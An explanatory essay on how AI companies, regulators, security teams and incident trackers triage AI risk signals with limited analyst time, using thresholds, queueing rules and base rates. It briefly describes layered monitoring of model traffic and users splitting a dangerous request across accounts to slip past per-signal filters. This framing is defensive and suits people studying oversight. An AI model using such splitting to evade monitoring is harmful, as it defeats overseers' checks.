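# Triage of AI risk signals when analyst time is scarce

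## What does triage of AI risk signals involve, and why is analyst time the limit?

Triage, a term from emergency medicine, means sorting cases by the response they need when there are too many to examine in full. Organisations that build, regulate or monitor AI now do something similar with signals, which are reports, alerts or observations that might point to a risk from an AI system. They have only partial evidence, and often only hours, to decide which signals deserve a response.

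### One day's queue

The following queue is invented, though two of its items resemble cases that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, listed in September 2026. A company sells access to a language model. Two analysts check its incoming signals, and on this particular Tuesday they have twelve hours of checking time between them. By ten in the morning the queue holds:

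- a letter from a clinic, whose note-taking software runs on the company's model. The software wrote into a patient's record that she uses an illegal drug. She does not, and a doctor refused her pain relief because of it;
- a post by a security researcher, who writes that the model can produce a working attack on a common brand of router;
- an anonymous email about a user who has been asking the model how to plan a stabbing;
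- sixty flags from an automatic filter that screens conversations, and a second copy of a complaint that the analysts settled last week.

The clinic's letter is an incident report. An incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual harm, and checking one means reconstructing what happened. Here the analysts need the recording of the appointment, the software's output and some idea of how many other records contain the same kind of error. If a nurse had struck out the entry before anyone relied on it, the letter would have described a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an incident and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database includes them, while the EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened.

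The researcher's post is a capability report, a claim that an AI system can now do something that matters for safety. Perhaps nobody has attacked a router yet, so the company's logs may contain nothing useful. An analyst has to run the attack on a test device and then check whether an older model can do it too.

The email is a misuse claim, which means it alleges that someone has used, or is about to use, an AI system to cause harm. The evidence is in one user's account and in whatever the sender knows. The stabbing could happen while an analyst waits for more evidence.

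Suppose the clinic's case takes four hours, the router test eight, the email two, and each flag ten minutes. The total is 24 hours of work, but the analysts have only 12. In triage, they choose one of three outcomes for every signal: act (respond or investigate now), watch (keep the case open with a set review date or trigger), or close (spend no more time on it). They might act on the email and the clinic's letter, close the duplicate, and watch the router claim. A review trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that would move a case from watch to act. For the router claim, it could be a second researcher getting the same result.

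They now have six hours left, enough for 36 of the 60 flags. They choose the 36 by ranking, which means ordering open cases by how soon an analyst should look at them. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the ranking system in Microsoft's security software and separates ranking from judging whether a case is real. A real but trivial case should wait behind a doubtful one with worse consequences.

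### Real signals and false alarms

A filter picked the sixty flags out of a much larger pool of conversations, and four terms describe how well such a filter works. In another invented example, 1,000 signals arrive in a month and 20 of them are real.

| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all signals of a given kind that turn out to be real, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged signals that are real, here 16%. The miss rate is the share of real cases that the filter did not flag or an analyst wrongly closed, here four out of 20, or 20%. The threshold is the level of evidence or severity at which a case moves to a stronger response. Lowering it would catch some of the four missed cases but also let through more of the 980 harmless signals. Because harmless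 signals far outnumber real ones, even a fairly good filter sends analysts mostly false alarms.

A team learns its precision by checking the 100 flagged cases, which is already part of its job, but it learns nothing about the other four unless someone also checks the 900 unflagged cases.

### Who does the sorting

Safety teams at AI companies see the most signals. Sidhu and colleagues describe layers of automatic monitoring. Fast filters screen what users type and what the model answers, slower classifiers recheck whatever those filters flag, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for faults that neither caught. The teams also receive complaints and outside research. They have the widest choice of responses, because the company can read its own logs, suspend an account, or change the model. A false alarm may lock out a novelist who was writing a murder scene, but a missed fault can do much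 more harm because it recurs in every product built on the model.

Regulators depend more on what others send them. Under California's SB 53, for instance, developers of the most advanced models must report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Depending on the law, a regulator may be able to demand documents, order a change or seek a fine. Investigating a weak report takes weeks of a small staff's time and damages the agency's credibility somewhat. If the agency closes a sound report, the company is left to handle the hazard and may be reluctant to publicise it.

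A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and handles security alerts. It deals with AI both as something to defend and as a tool attackers use. Its analysts can restrict a user's privileges, disconnect a compromised machine or remove malicious files, according to *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), a Microsoft study. The most junior analysts usually cannot. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper on tools for security staff, describes first-tier analysts with little or no authority to act, who pass suspicious cases up the chain. Passing a case to someone with the authority to order a stronger response is called escalation. A SOC that overreacts may take a working payroll server offline, while one that misses a case leaves the intruder in the system. The most common SOC metric for ten years running has been "number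 of incidents handled", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, but it is not much help here because it also counts wrongly closed cases.

Incident trackers are public databases that collect and classify reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, while the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws on the news media. Trackers can do little beyond publishing, and much of their material is old when it arrives. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a report on a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT, and a 2022 news story about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. A tracker can therefore work slowly,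 but errors are more serious. A false entry publicly ties a person or a company to harm that an AI system did not cause, and a missing entry leaves researchers and legislators with an undercount.

### Attention as the scarce good

All four groups could collect more signals than they do now, and most could buy software to help, but they cannot easily add analyst capacity, the hours of skilled checking available in a given period. In a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world, Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. As a result, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to ration the attention that is left. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the essay's best-known passage.

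In *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World*, Simon argued that information mostly takes up the recipient's time and rather little of the sender's. The researcher in the invented queue may have written the router post in ten minutes, but checking it takes a day. Simon also argued that a new machine or department meant to relieve overload helps only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. He described a foreign ministry that failed this test (quoted by Caulfield, 2018). Its teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of news, so it replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the minister, could read all the output. An AI company makes the same mistake if it adds another monitor to its model without removing anything from the analysts' queue.

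The political scientist Karl Deutsch, speaking on the same panel, thought Simon's picture was too simple. He saw attention as a chain of operations: noticing something, tracking it, working out what it resembles, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. Glancing at a flag is only the start of that chain, so a team can look at every flag and still deal with very few. Deutsch also wanted some redundancy in the system so that a message could still get through if one point was blocked, which is a fair reason not to make filters as lean as possible.

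Computer security offers some figures on how scarce analysts' attention is in practice. The figures now in circulation come from three Microsoft researchers, Freitas and colleagues, who write that large organisations can see up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. They cite an earlier paper by two of the three, *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026), which gives the figures in one sentence and attributes them to "internal measurements". That sentence refers to organisations in general, not large ones specifically, and doesn't give the sample, the period or a definition of "resolved".

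"Up to" also means that 232 is the top of a range, not a typical day. And "incident" has a different meaning in a SOC than it does above. There it means a bundle of related alerts for an analyst to investigate, which may well prove harmless. An unresolved incident could be an attack that nobody noticed or a false alarm that someone glanced at but never marked as closed.

Other estimates use different units but give similar results. The 2024 Microsoft study cites an estimate that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. Morning Consult's *Global Security Operations Center Study Results* (2023), a survey of 1,000 SOC staff in ten countries, found that respondents got to 49% of the alerts they were supposed to review in a day, and that 63% of the threats they did review were low priority or false. A 2026 survey of 649 practitioners, commissioned by the AI company Crogl and reported by CIO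 Dive, found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which 37% were investigated. Most of these numbers are staff estimates or vendors' own figures, and security vendors benefit when analysts seem overwhelmed. The sources differ widely on alert volume. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in SOCs, notes that no standard benchmark exists and puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day. The share of alerts that gets proper treatment is more consistent, somewhere between a third and a half. Many teams do not get through their queues, and all of these sources would have to be badly wrong for that basic finding to be false.

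In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes per high-severity alert. At that pace, Microsoft's 232 cases would take 39 to 77 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for roughly five to ten people. The actual time could be lower, because many cases are minor, or higher, because one incident may contain several alerts. Sidhu and colleagues expect a similar shortage of analyst time in the monitoring of AI systems, where people have to validate the alerts that automatic detectors raise. Long queues also wear down the people who read them, an effect known as alert fatigue.

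### When more analysts would not help

One way to tell whether analyst attention is the limit is to ask whether cases would still get stuck with twice as many analysts. Sometimes they would, which means something else is in short supply.

Analysts can also miss signals because the data never reaches them. Freitas and colleagues point out that their ranking system cannot surface an attack that no detector reported as an incident, and a person reading the queue can't find it there either. Such gaps are large in AI services. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some signs of harm are also scattered among the developer, the cloud provider and the firms that build on the model, so none of them sees the whole. Security managers seem to consider poor visibility a serious problem. In a survey by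 the SANS Institute (2026), a training organisation, 24% of security leaders named poor visibility across the enterprise as their biggest barrier, ahead of staffing. Only 69 executives took that part of the survey, so this is about 17 people. The 444 practitioners in the other part most often chose a lack of skilled staff, and both groups may be right about the part of the problem they see.

An organisation can also lack authority. The company in the invented queue can read the suspected attacker's conversations, close the account and call the police, but it cannot search their flat. A tracker that receives the same email cannot even read the conversations, and hiring more editors would not change that.

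The ability to fix what triage finds can also be a limit. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that the company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few maintainers. By 2 November its public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes in the preceding eight weeks.

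VulnCheck is a security vendor and a persistent critic of the project, and its count needs two corrections. As Cornelißen (2026) objects in *Glasswing*, the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. It is probably also out of date, since VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. But delays in updating the ledger can hardly explain 15 fixes against nearly 12,000 findings on their own. Anthropic had also made public only 19% of the findings, so many were not yet in any public record.

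Part of this is Simon's problem again, this time for the people who receive the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Better sorting before the reports go out can spare maintainers the work of rejecting false ones. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Every real flaw among the 99 still needs a patch that a maintainer will accept and release, which sorting does not produce.

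## When is a signal worth an analyst's time?

The two analysts in the invented queue had 12 hours to do 24 hours of work, and they chose among the signals largely by intuition. To choose better, they would need rough estimates of how likely each signal is to be real, how much harm a prompt response would avoid, and what resources checking and responding would take. The arithmetic is simple, and doctors and statisticians worked out most of it decades ago. Believable inputs are much harder to find, so the worked examples here use invented figures.

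### When to act

Let p be the probability that a signal is real, h the harm that acting now would avoid if the signal is real, and k the cost of acting. Acting avoids p × h of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when p × h is greater than k, or equivalently when p is greater than k/h.

For the anonymous email about the planned stabbing, we can measure harm in points, where one point is the harm of wrongly locking someone out of their account for a day. We assume a stabbing does 4,000 points of harm. Suspending the account would probably not stop a determined attacker, but if it works one time in 20, it prevents an average of 200 points of harm when the threat is real. A wrongful suspension does one point of harm, so the company should suspend the account once the probability of a real threat passes 1 in 200, or 0.5%. A call to the police might work half the time, which would prevent an average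 of 2,000 points, but sending officers to an innocent person's door does perhaps 100 points of harm. The threshold for calling is therefore 5%, and a probability between the two thresholds justifies a suspension but not a call.

Medicine has the same rule in a slightly different form. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) state in *The threshold model revisited* that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm to a patient who does not. For the call to the police, B is 1,900 points (2,000 minus the 100 deducted for the call) and H is 100, so the threshold is again 5%.

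Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. In their example, a patient who has had one blood clot may have another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence only when the new clot appears, so the "disease" and the harm that treatment should prevent are the same event, and a model that includes it in both the probability and the severity counts that event twice. They recommend treating the underlying condition as certain and considering only the risk of the outcome. If a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, it is worth giving when the risk of a clot is above 2%/80%, or 2.5%.

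Analysts can make a version of this mistake in triage. An analyst may give the stabbing threat a probability of only 10% because few people carry out such plans, and then reduce the harm from 4,000 points to 400 for the same reason. This makes the threat look ten times less serious than it should. Before scoring anything, it helps to write down whether "real" means that the user typed the messages, that he means them, or that he will attack someone.

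### When to check first

Besides acting on a signal or doing nothing, a team can check it. Checking is valuable only if the result might change what the team does, however interesting that result may be. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a proof of this by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that deciding after seeing free information is never worse in expectation than deciding without it, and is strictly better if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision.

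Good's proof assumes, among other things, that looking at something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates this assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. An analyst who writes to a suspected attacker to ask what he meant violates the same assumption, because the message can change what the suspect does next.

The value of a check has to be weighed against the analyst hours it takes. Suppose acting on a signal always loses 10 points but prevents a loss of 100 if the signal is real. Acting is then worthwhile when the signal has more than a 10% chance of being real. A perfect check takes three hours. Without it, the team would ignore signals below the 10% threshold and act on those above it. The check therefore gains 90 points when a signal below the threshold is real and saves 10 points when one above it is false.

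| Probability that the signal is real | Best choice without a check | Value of the check (points) | Value per analyst hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 3 |
| 30% | Act | 7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | Act | 5 | 1.7 |
| 95% | Act | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Checking is most valuable at the threshold, where the team is least sure what to do. Whether it is worth doing depends on what else the analyst could do with the time. If an hour on the next-best case is worth two points, the check has to be worth at least six, which it is when the probability is between about 7% and 40%. Below 7% the team should close the signal, and above 40% it should act without checking. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived the same kind of cut-offs in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They advised doctors to withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat without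 further tests above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between.

The range of probabilities at which a signal is worth checking narrows as the team gets busier. At 2.5 points an hour it runs from about 8% to 25%, and at three points it disappears. An overloaded team should therefore close more of its doubtful signals and act on more of its likely ones without checking further, though many managers would find the latter uncomfortable.

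Delay lowers the upper limit of the band. If a tenth of the avoidable harm occurs during the three hours of checking, the value of the check at 30% drops from seven points to four, and the team should act immediately.

Real checks are also worth less than the table implies. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for public health modellers, treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on the value of any actual study. Analysts also make mistakes. In a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), the automatic system detected 98.4% of attacks and the analyst judged 90% of real ones correctly. When the analyst had time for only 12% of the alerts, 97.1% of attacks still led to a response. With time for all of them, the share fell to 88.5%, because the analyst could now mistakenly dismiss any real attack. False alarms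 that led to action also fell, from 12.6% to 0.7%. Whether that is a good trade depends on h and k, and for a catastrophic harm it may well not be.

*After the Breach* (2024) reviewed 11 systems for analysing security alerts and found that only one took the analyst's time into account, although saving that time is the main reason for building them. Analyst time is also hard to measure. *From Hype to ROI* points out that most industry figures record how long a case stayed open, including time in a queue, rather than how long anyone worked on it. Its model instead relies on estimates from experienced staff, and assumes that 20% of the effort on an alert goes into triage, 50% into analysis and 30% into documentation. On those assumptions, a team that times only the analysis would underestimate the time spent on an alert by half.

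### Why most flags are false

People tend to neglect the base rate when they judge how likely a flagged signal is to be real, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. The standard account for security work, Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

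Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave traces in ten records each, so only 20 of the million records are part of an attack. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can raise a false alarm on no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, counting each group of ten records as one event, it raises 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. About 2% of alarms are then real, and Axelsson writes that by that point no one will care when the alarm goes off.

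He admitted that his input probabilities were subjective, but later measurements suggest that the imbalance is realistic. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a study of one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Detectors had already picked those alerts out of the raw records, so real cases were still very rare among the alerts that reached people.

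The same effect appears in a queue of AI signals with much less extreme numbers. Suppose 1,000 signals arrive each week and ten are real. A filter catches 90% of the real ones, which is nine, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is 49 or 50. It flags about 58 signals, of which about 15% are real. If the team can check 30 a week, the backlog grows by about 28 a week. If the analysts choose those 30 at random from the week's flags, they find between four and five of the ten real cases. This is still far better than having no filter, because 30 random checks among all 1,000 signals would find one real case about every three weeks.

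A more sensitive filter would hardly help this team. If it caught all ten real cases with the same false alarm rate, the analysts would find about five. If the team instead raised the filter's threshold so that it caught only eight of the ten but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would flag about 28 signals. The analysts could check every one and would find all eight real cases. Axelsson similarly concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. Some filters would miss more real cases for the same reduction in false alarms, and only random audits of unflagged signals would show how many the stricter setting misses.

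### Three cases and ten hours

Flags differ in how likely they are to be real and how much they matter, and some take far longer to check than others. Suppose a team has ten analyst hours today and three open cases. Finishing a case lets the team prevent the harm if the case is real, but half-finishing it achieves nothing.

| Case | Probability real | Harm (points) | Hours | Expected harm avoided | Per hour |
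|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 0.05 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| C | 0.95 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Ranking signals by value per hour can avoid less harm overall when time is limited. A team with ten hours starts with A, which has the highest value per hour and takes two hours. B no longer fits in the remaining eight, so the team does C. A and C together avoid 13.9 points of expected harm, while spending all ten hours on B would have avoided 50.

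Ranking cases by value per hour fails when cases are large, because they can't be divided to fit the time available. It works well when every case is small compared with that time, since little is left over at the end. When one case would fill the day, the team has to compare whole plans for the day, not just individual cases. Otherwise it keeps choosing small cases that are slightly more efficient and never starts the largest investigations.

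Breaking up the large case usually works better still. Suppose a one-hour first look clears 80% of cases like B and never clears a real one. The other 20% need the remaining nine hours. The expected time for B falls to 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.8 hours, so its value rises to about 18 points per hour and it moves to the top of the list. On four days out of five, the first look clears B and the team still has time for A and C. Otherwise, the probability that B is real rises from 5% to 25%, which easily justifies the other nine hours. The expected total for the day is about 61 points.

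That total holds only if the first look dismisses no real cases. If it dismissed some while still clearing 80% of all cases, the plan would beat working straight through B only if it lost fewer than about 22% of the real ones. A team should test the first look on old cases with known outcomes before relying on it.

First looks of this kind are common in security work. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) assumes that junior analysts can settle half of the alerts needing human review in an average of ten minutes each, and that the other half take two more hours of senior time. At $70 an hour, the average alert costs about $80, and all but $12 of that is senior time. If the first look settled 80% of these alerts, the average would drop to about $40. These are rough assumptions, but they suggest that a better first look can save more than a faster full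 investigation.

A good first check rules out the most explanations for the least effort. *HESP* (2026), a paper on software agents that sort security alerts, gives the example of a sudden rise in failed logins on a web server. The cause could be an attack with stolen passwords, an authorised security scan, a misread health check or an administration page that someone has left open to the public. Looking up the source address in a database of known attackers is slow and gives the same result for several of these causes. Reading the page's settings is quick and shows whether it is open, but an analyst will do this only if they have thought of that explanation.

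In the invented queue, the eight-hour device test of the router claim could wait until someone has asked the researcher for the exact prompt and tried it on an older model. If the older model produces the same attack, the claim may still matter, but it no longer shows that the new model can do something the older one can't.

### Why queues grow so long

The ten-hour example assumes that all the cases are there at the start. In practice they arrive at irregular times, and the wait depends on how busy the team is. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one analyst handles them one at a time, and the time each takes varies randomly around an average. The average wait before work begins on a case is then ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average time per case, where ρ is the analyst's load, the fraction of working time that cases fill.

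| Load | Average wait, in multiples of the time per case |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

With two-hour cases, the wait is eight working hours at 80% load and 38 at 95%, almost a full working week. The wait rises steeply because cases arrive irregularly. When four come in together, the analyst clears the backlog in the gaps between later ones, and at 95% load there are hardly any gaps. Quiet hours earlier in the week do not help, because nobody can check a signal before it arrives. At 100% load or above, the queue keeps growing, as it does for the team with 58 flags and 30 checks a week.

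Waits grow even longer when signals arrive in bursts. If analysts are busy 80% of the time, doubling the relative variation in the gaps between arrivals raises the average wait from four times the time per case to about ten times, according to an approximation called Kingman's formula. AI signals probably do arrive in bursts, since a new model or a widely shared jailbreak can set off many reports within a day or two. Leaving analysts idle for a fifth of the week keeps urgent cases from waiting for days, though a manager may take the idle time as a sign that the team is too large.

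The order in which analysts handle cases also matters. Suppose case 1 loses c₁ points for each hour it waits and takes t₁ hours to handle, while case 2 loses c₂ points per hour and takes t₂ hours. Handling case 1 first makes case 2 wait t₁ hours, which loses c₂ × t₁ points. The reverse order loses c₁ × t₂ points. Case 1 should therefore go first if c₁/t₁ is larger than c₂/t₂. In a longer queue, analysts should always take the case with the highest c/t next. Queueing theorists call this the c-mu rule because they write the rate of work as μ (one divided by the average hours per case) and rank cases by c × μ.

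In the invented queue, suppose each hour of delay on the stabbing email does ten points of harm, and the email takes two hours to check. An hour's delay on the clinic's letter does six points, because the software may be writing errors into other records, and the letter takes four hours to check. An hour's delay on the router claim does eight points, and the test takes eight hours. Dividing the points by the hours of work gives scores of 5, 1.5 and 1, so the email goes first and the router test last, even though an hour's delay does more harm on the router claim than on the letter.

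*Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which this order is the best possible. The conditions are that one server handles the cases, cases arrive at random, the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution, the server can interrupt a case when a more urgent one arrives, and each further day of delay to a given case does the same harm. AI signals often break the last condition. A leaked attack method, for example, may do little harm on the first day but a great deal once it spreads.

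The generalised c-mu rule is an obvious repair, since it uses the current harm from delaying each case, updated as the case ages, but it handles deadlines badly. If a company must file a report within 15 days, delay does no harm until the sixteenth day, so the team would prioritise the report only after missing the deadline. Li and colleagues propose ranking cases by the harm expected from delay a little later, and looking further ahead the busier the system is. For two-hour cases, the average look-ahead in their formula is four hours if a case arrives every four hours, and ten hours if one arrives every two and a half hours. In their simulations, this method beat the others they compared.

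Teams rarely know what kind of case they are dealing with, and often rely on a classifier to guess. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) show in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* that ranking cases by predicted type, as if the prediction were certain, is not optimal. Suppose 15% of the signals that a filter labels "threat" are real, and each hour of delay on a real threat does 20 points of harm. Of the signals it labels "medical error", 80% are real, and each hour of delay on a real error does six points of harm. If delaying a false alarm does no harm and both kinds take equally long to handle, ranking by the labels alone would put threats first. But an hour's delay does three points of harm on average for signals labeled "threat" and 4.8 for those labeled "medical error", so the latter should go first.

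Lee and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on a simulated content-moderation queue built from real online comments. The correction did better than the best of 672 versions of a much more complicated reinforcement-learning method. Its weights come from the classifier's error rates, which a team can tabulate from past cases.

A team doesn't need to know the average hours per case at the start either. It can begin with guesses and correct them as it closes cases. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) finds that, for a single server, using the averages observed so far instead of the true ones adds only a limited amount to the total harm from delay, however long the system runs. Closed cases help much less with estimating c, because they show how long the work took but seldom how much harm an extra day's delay would have done.

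The c-mu rule also assumes that analysts will eventually get to every case, so it only sets the order in which they handle them. A team whose load is above 100% has to close some signals unread. To choose which ones, it needs the expected harm avoided per hour and the check for large cases like B.

### Invented probabilities

All of these rules require an estimate of p, but a new kind of AI misuse may have no past cases to base it on. An analyst who writes 0.05 might have written 0.02 on another day. Multiplying 0.05 by a harm of 1,000 points gives 50, which looks precise but is no more reliable than the original guess.

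A probability range helps if the analyst works out what it means for the decision. Suppose the probability for case B is between 1% and 10%. With the first look included, B is worth between about 4 and 36 points an hour, and A is worth 6. B matches A when its probability is 1.7%. The analysts only have to agree on whether B's probability is above 1.7%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number. If the whole range were on one side of 1.7%, they would have no need to argue. Later evidence moves the range by its likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better the evidence fits a real case than a false one.

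Stating probabilities as ranges has a theoretical drawback. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that Good's result about free information does not hold in general for people who use ranges, under the plausible decision rules. Such a person may do better, by their own standards, to refuse free evidence. For a triage team, this seems a smaller danger than false precision, because the team's evidence is never free and its guesses can easily be wrong by a factor of five.

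### Tiny chances of vast harm

Some harms are so large that they dominate any ranking by expected value. Suppose an anonymous sender claims that someone will use an AI system to release a disease that kills a billion people. If analysts put the chance at even one in a million, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and the message goes ahead of everything else in the queue. If they put it at one in a billion, the next sender can claim that everyone on Earth will die. Because it is so easy to exaggerate, analysts should assign lower probabilities to larger claimed harms, but nobody knows how much lower.

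Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a 2022 dialogue by Jeffrey Sanford Russell, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value, and the two consider how far this would help him plan against future muggings. The advice is sensible for analysts too, because a one-in-a-million estimate that an analyst made up in ten minutes mostly reflects the analyst's own thinking.

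No simple rule removes the problem of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous values. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

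Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories imply that we should give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. Timid theories imply that we should sometimes refuse a tiny drop in the probability of a prize, however much larger the prize would become. The remaining theories violate transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same choice arises with harms, where a reckless triage team would abandon the clinic's patient to pursue a very improbable rumour if the rumoured harm were large enough.

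The most obvious defence is to cap how much harm any one case can count for, but this makes the team timid. With a cap of 10,000 deaths, a case with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people ranks above one with a 0.9% chance of killing ten million. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* instead recommends ignoring very small probabilities, whatever the stakes. But the effect of a cut-off depends on how the team divides up its signals. If it ignores anything below one in a million, and 5,000 signals each have a one in two million chance of being real, it dismisses them all, even though the chance that at least one is real is about one in 400.

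*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introduction to the debate, collects several arguments for accepting the reckless conclusion because it follows from principles that are hard to give up. It also notes that some of those principles contradict each other. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can reasonably put formal decision theory aside when huge values lead it into paradox, much as they managed without it for most of history.

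A triage team can keep the cap for its ordinary ranking, where it does little damage, and reserve some hours, say two out of 12, for signals about catastrophic harm. Those signals then compete only with each other, and the team ranks them by how much an hour's work might change their probability. A message with no details soon drops down the list because analysts have nothing to check, while one that names a laboratory, an order number and a date can be tested that afternoon. The team can also see what it gives up. If an ordinary hour is worth two points, a two-hour reserve gives up four points a day. The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement, and senior managers should probably set it openly instead of leaving each analyst to decide how much alarm is warranted.

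This reasoning does not apply to every unlikely disaster. Case B has a 5% chance of being real and can be assessed with ordinary arithmetic. Calling such a case a Pascal's mugging does not justify closing it.

### Signals that share a cause

Adding up scores works only if the signals are independent. Suppose ten people report that a model can help make a nerve agent, and each report alone would have a 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is about 40% if they each tested the model independently, but still 5% if they all read the same post. Treating copies as confirmation lets one widely repeated rumour take up analyst time that other signals need.

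The opposite mistake, scoring related signals separately, is at least as serious. Ten accounts may each ask a harmless-looking part of a dangerous question. Scored one at a time, none reaches the threshold for a check, although together they would look like one person splitting up a request. Axelsson faced a version of this problem when deciding how many log records make up one event. He chose ten and acknowledged that different kinds of intrusion would need different units.

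The team can fix this by grouping related signals before scoring them and estimating one probability and one harm for the whole group. Security software already does some of this, and Ndichu and colleagues count 30 studies of methods for combining related alerts into a single account of an attack. If the sixty flags in the invented queue all come from one faulty filter rule, a ten-minute check of one flag may replace ten hours of work. But if a group wrongly includes a real case, an analyst who closes the group also closes that case. Checking the two or three signals that look least alike takes little time and reduces this risk.

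### Whose harm counts

With points, an analyst can compare a patient who went without pain relief with a household whose router someone might attack, but the score doesn't show who decided that one is worth 30 of the other. Adding up points also treats 1,000 people who each lose a hundredth of a point as equal to one person who loses ten points, which few people would accept if that one person were in front of them.

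The deeper problem for a company is that restricting a model loses it customers, while any harm from leaving the model unrestricted often falls on strangers. Djulbegovic and colleagues weight their threshold by how much a decision-maker cares about the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and the threshold rises in proportion. In the same way, a company that counts its own losses at three times their real weight will wait until a signal is three times as likely to be real before acting. Staff can do this without being dishonest, because they see the lost customers in the monthly figures and may never meet the strangers.

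Writing down the weights at least lets outsiders object to them. If patients' complaints always rank below large customers' security claims, the team can also reserve a share of checking time for the complaints, without deciding how to weigh patients' pain against router security. This protects people whose harms add little to the total, though it doesn't establish that the share is fair.

### Acting before the facts are in

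Much of the difficulty goes away when a response has a small downside and is easy to undo. The threshold for acting is k/h, so a response with a tenth of the k needs only a tenth of the probability, provided it avoids as much harm. Pausing an account for a day, with a k of one point, was justified at 0.5%, while calling the police required 5%. A pause can also reduce the harm done by waiting. If it stops most of that harm, the case drops down the c-mu ranking and analysts can work on other cases first.

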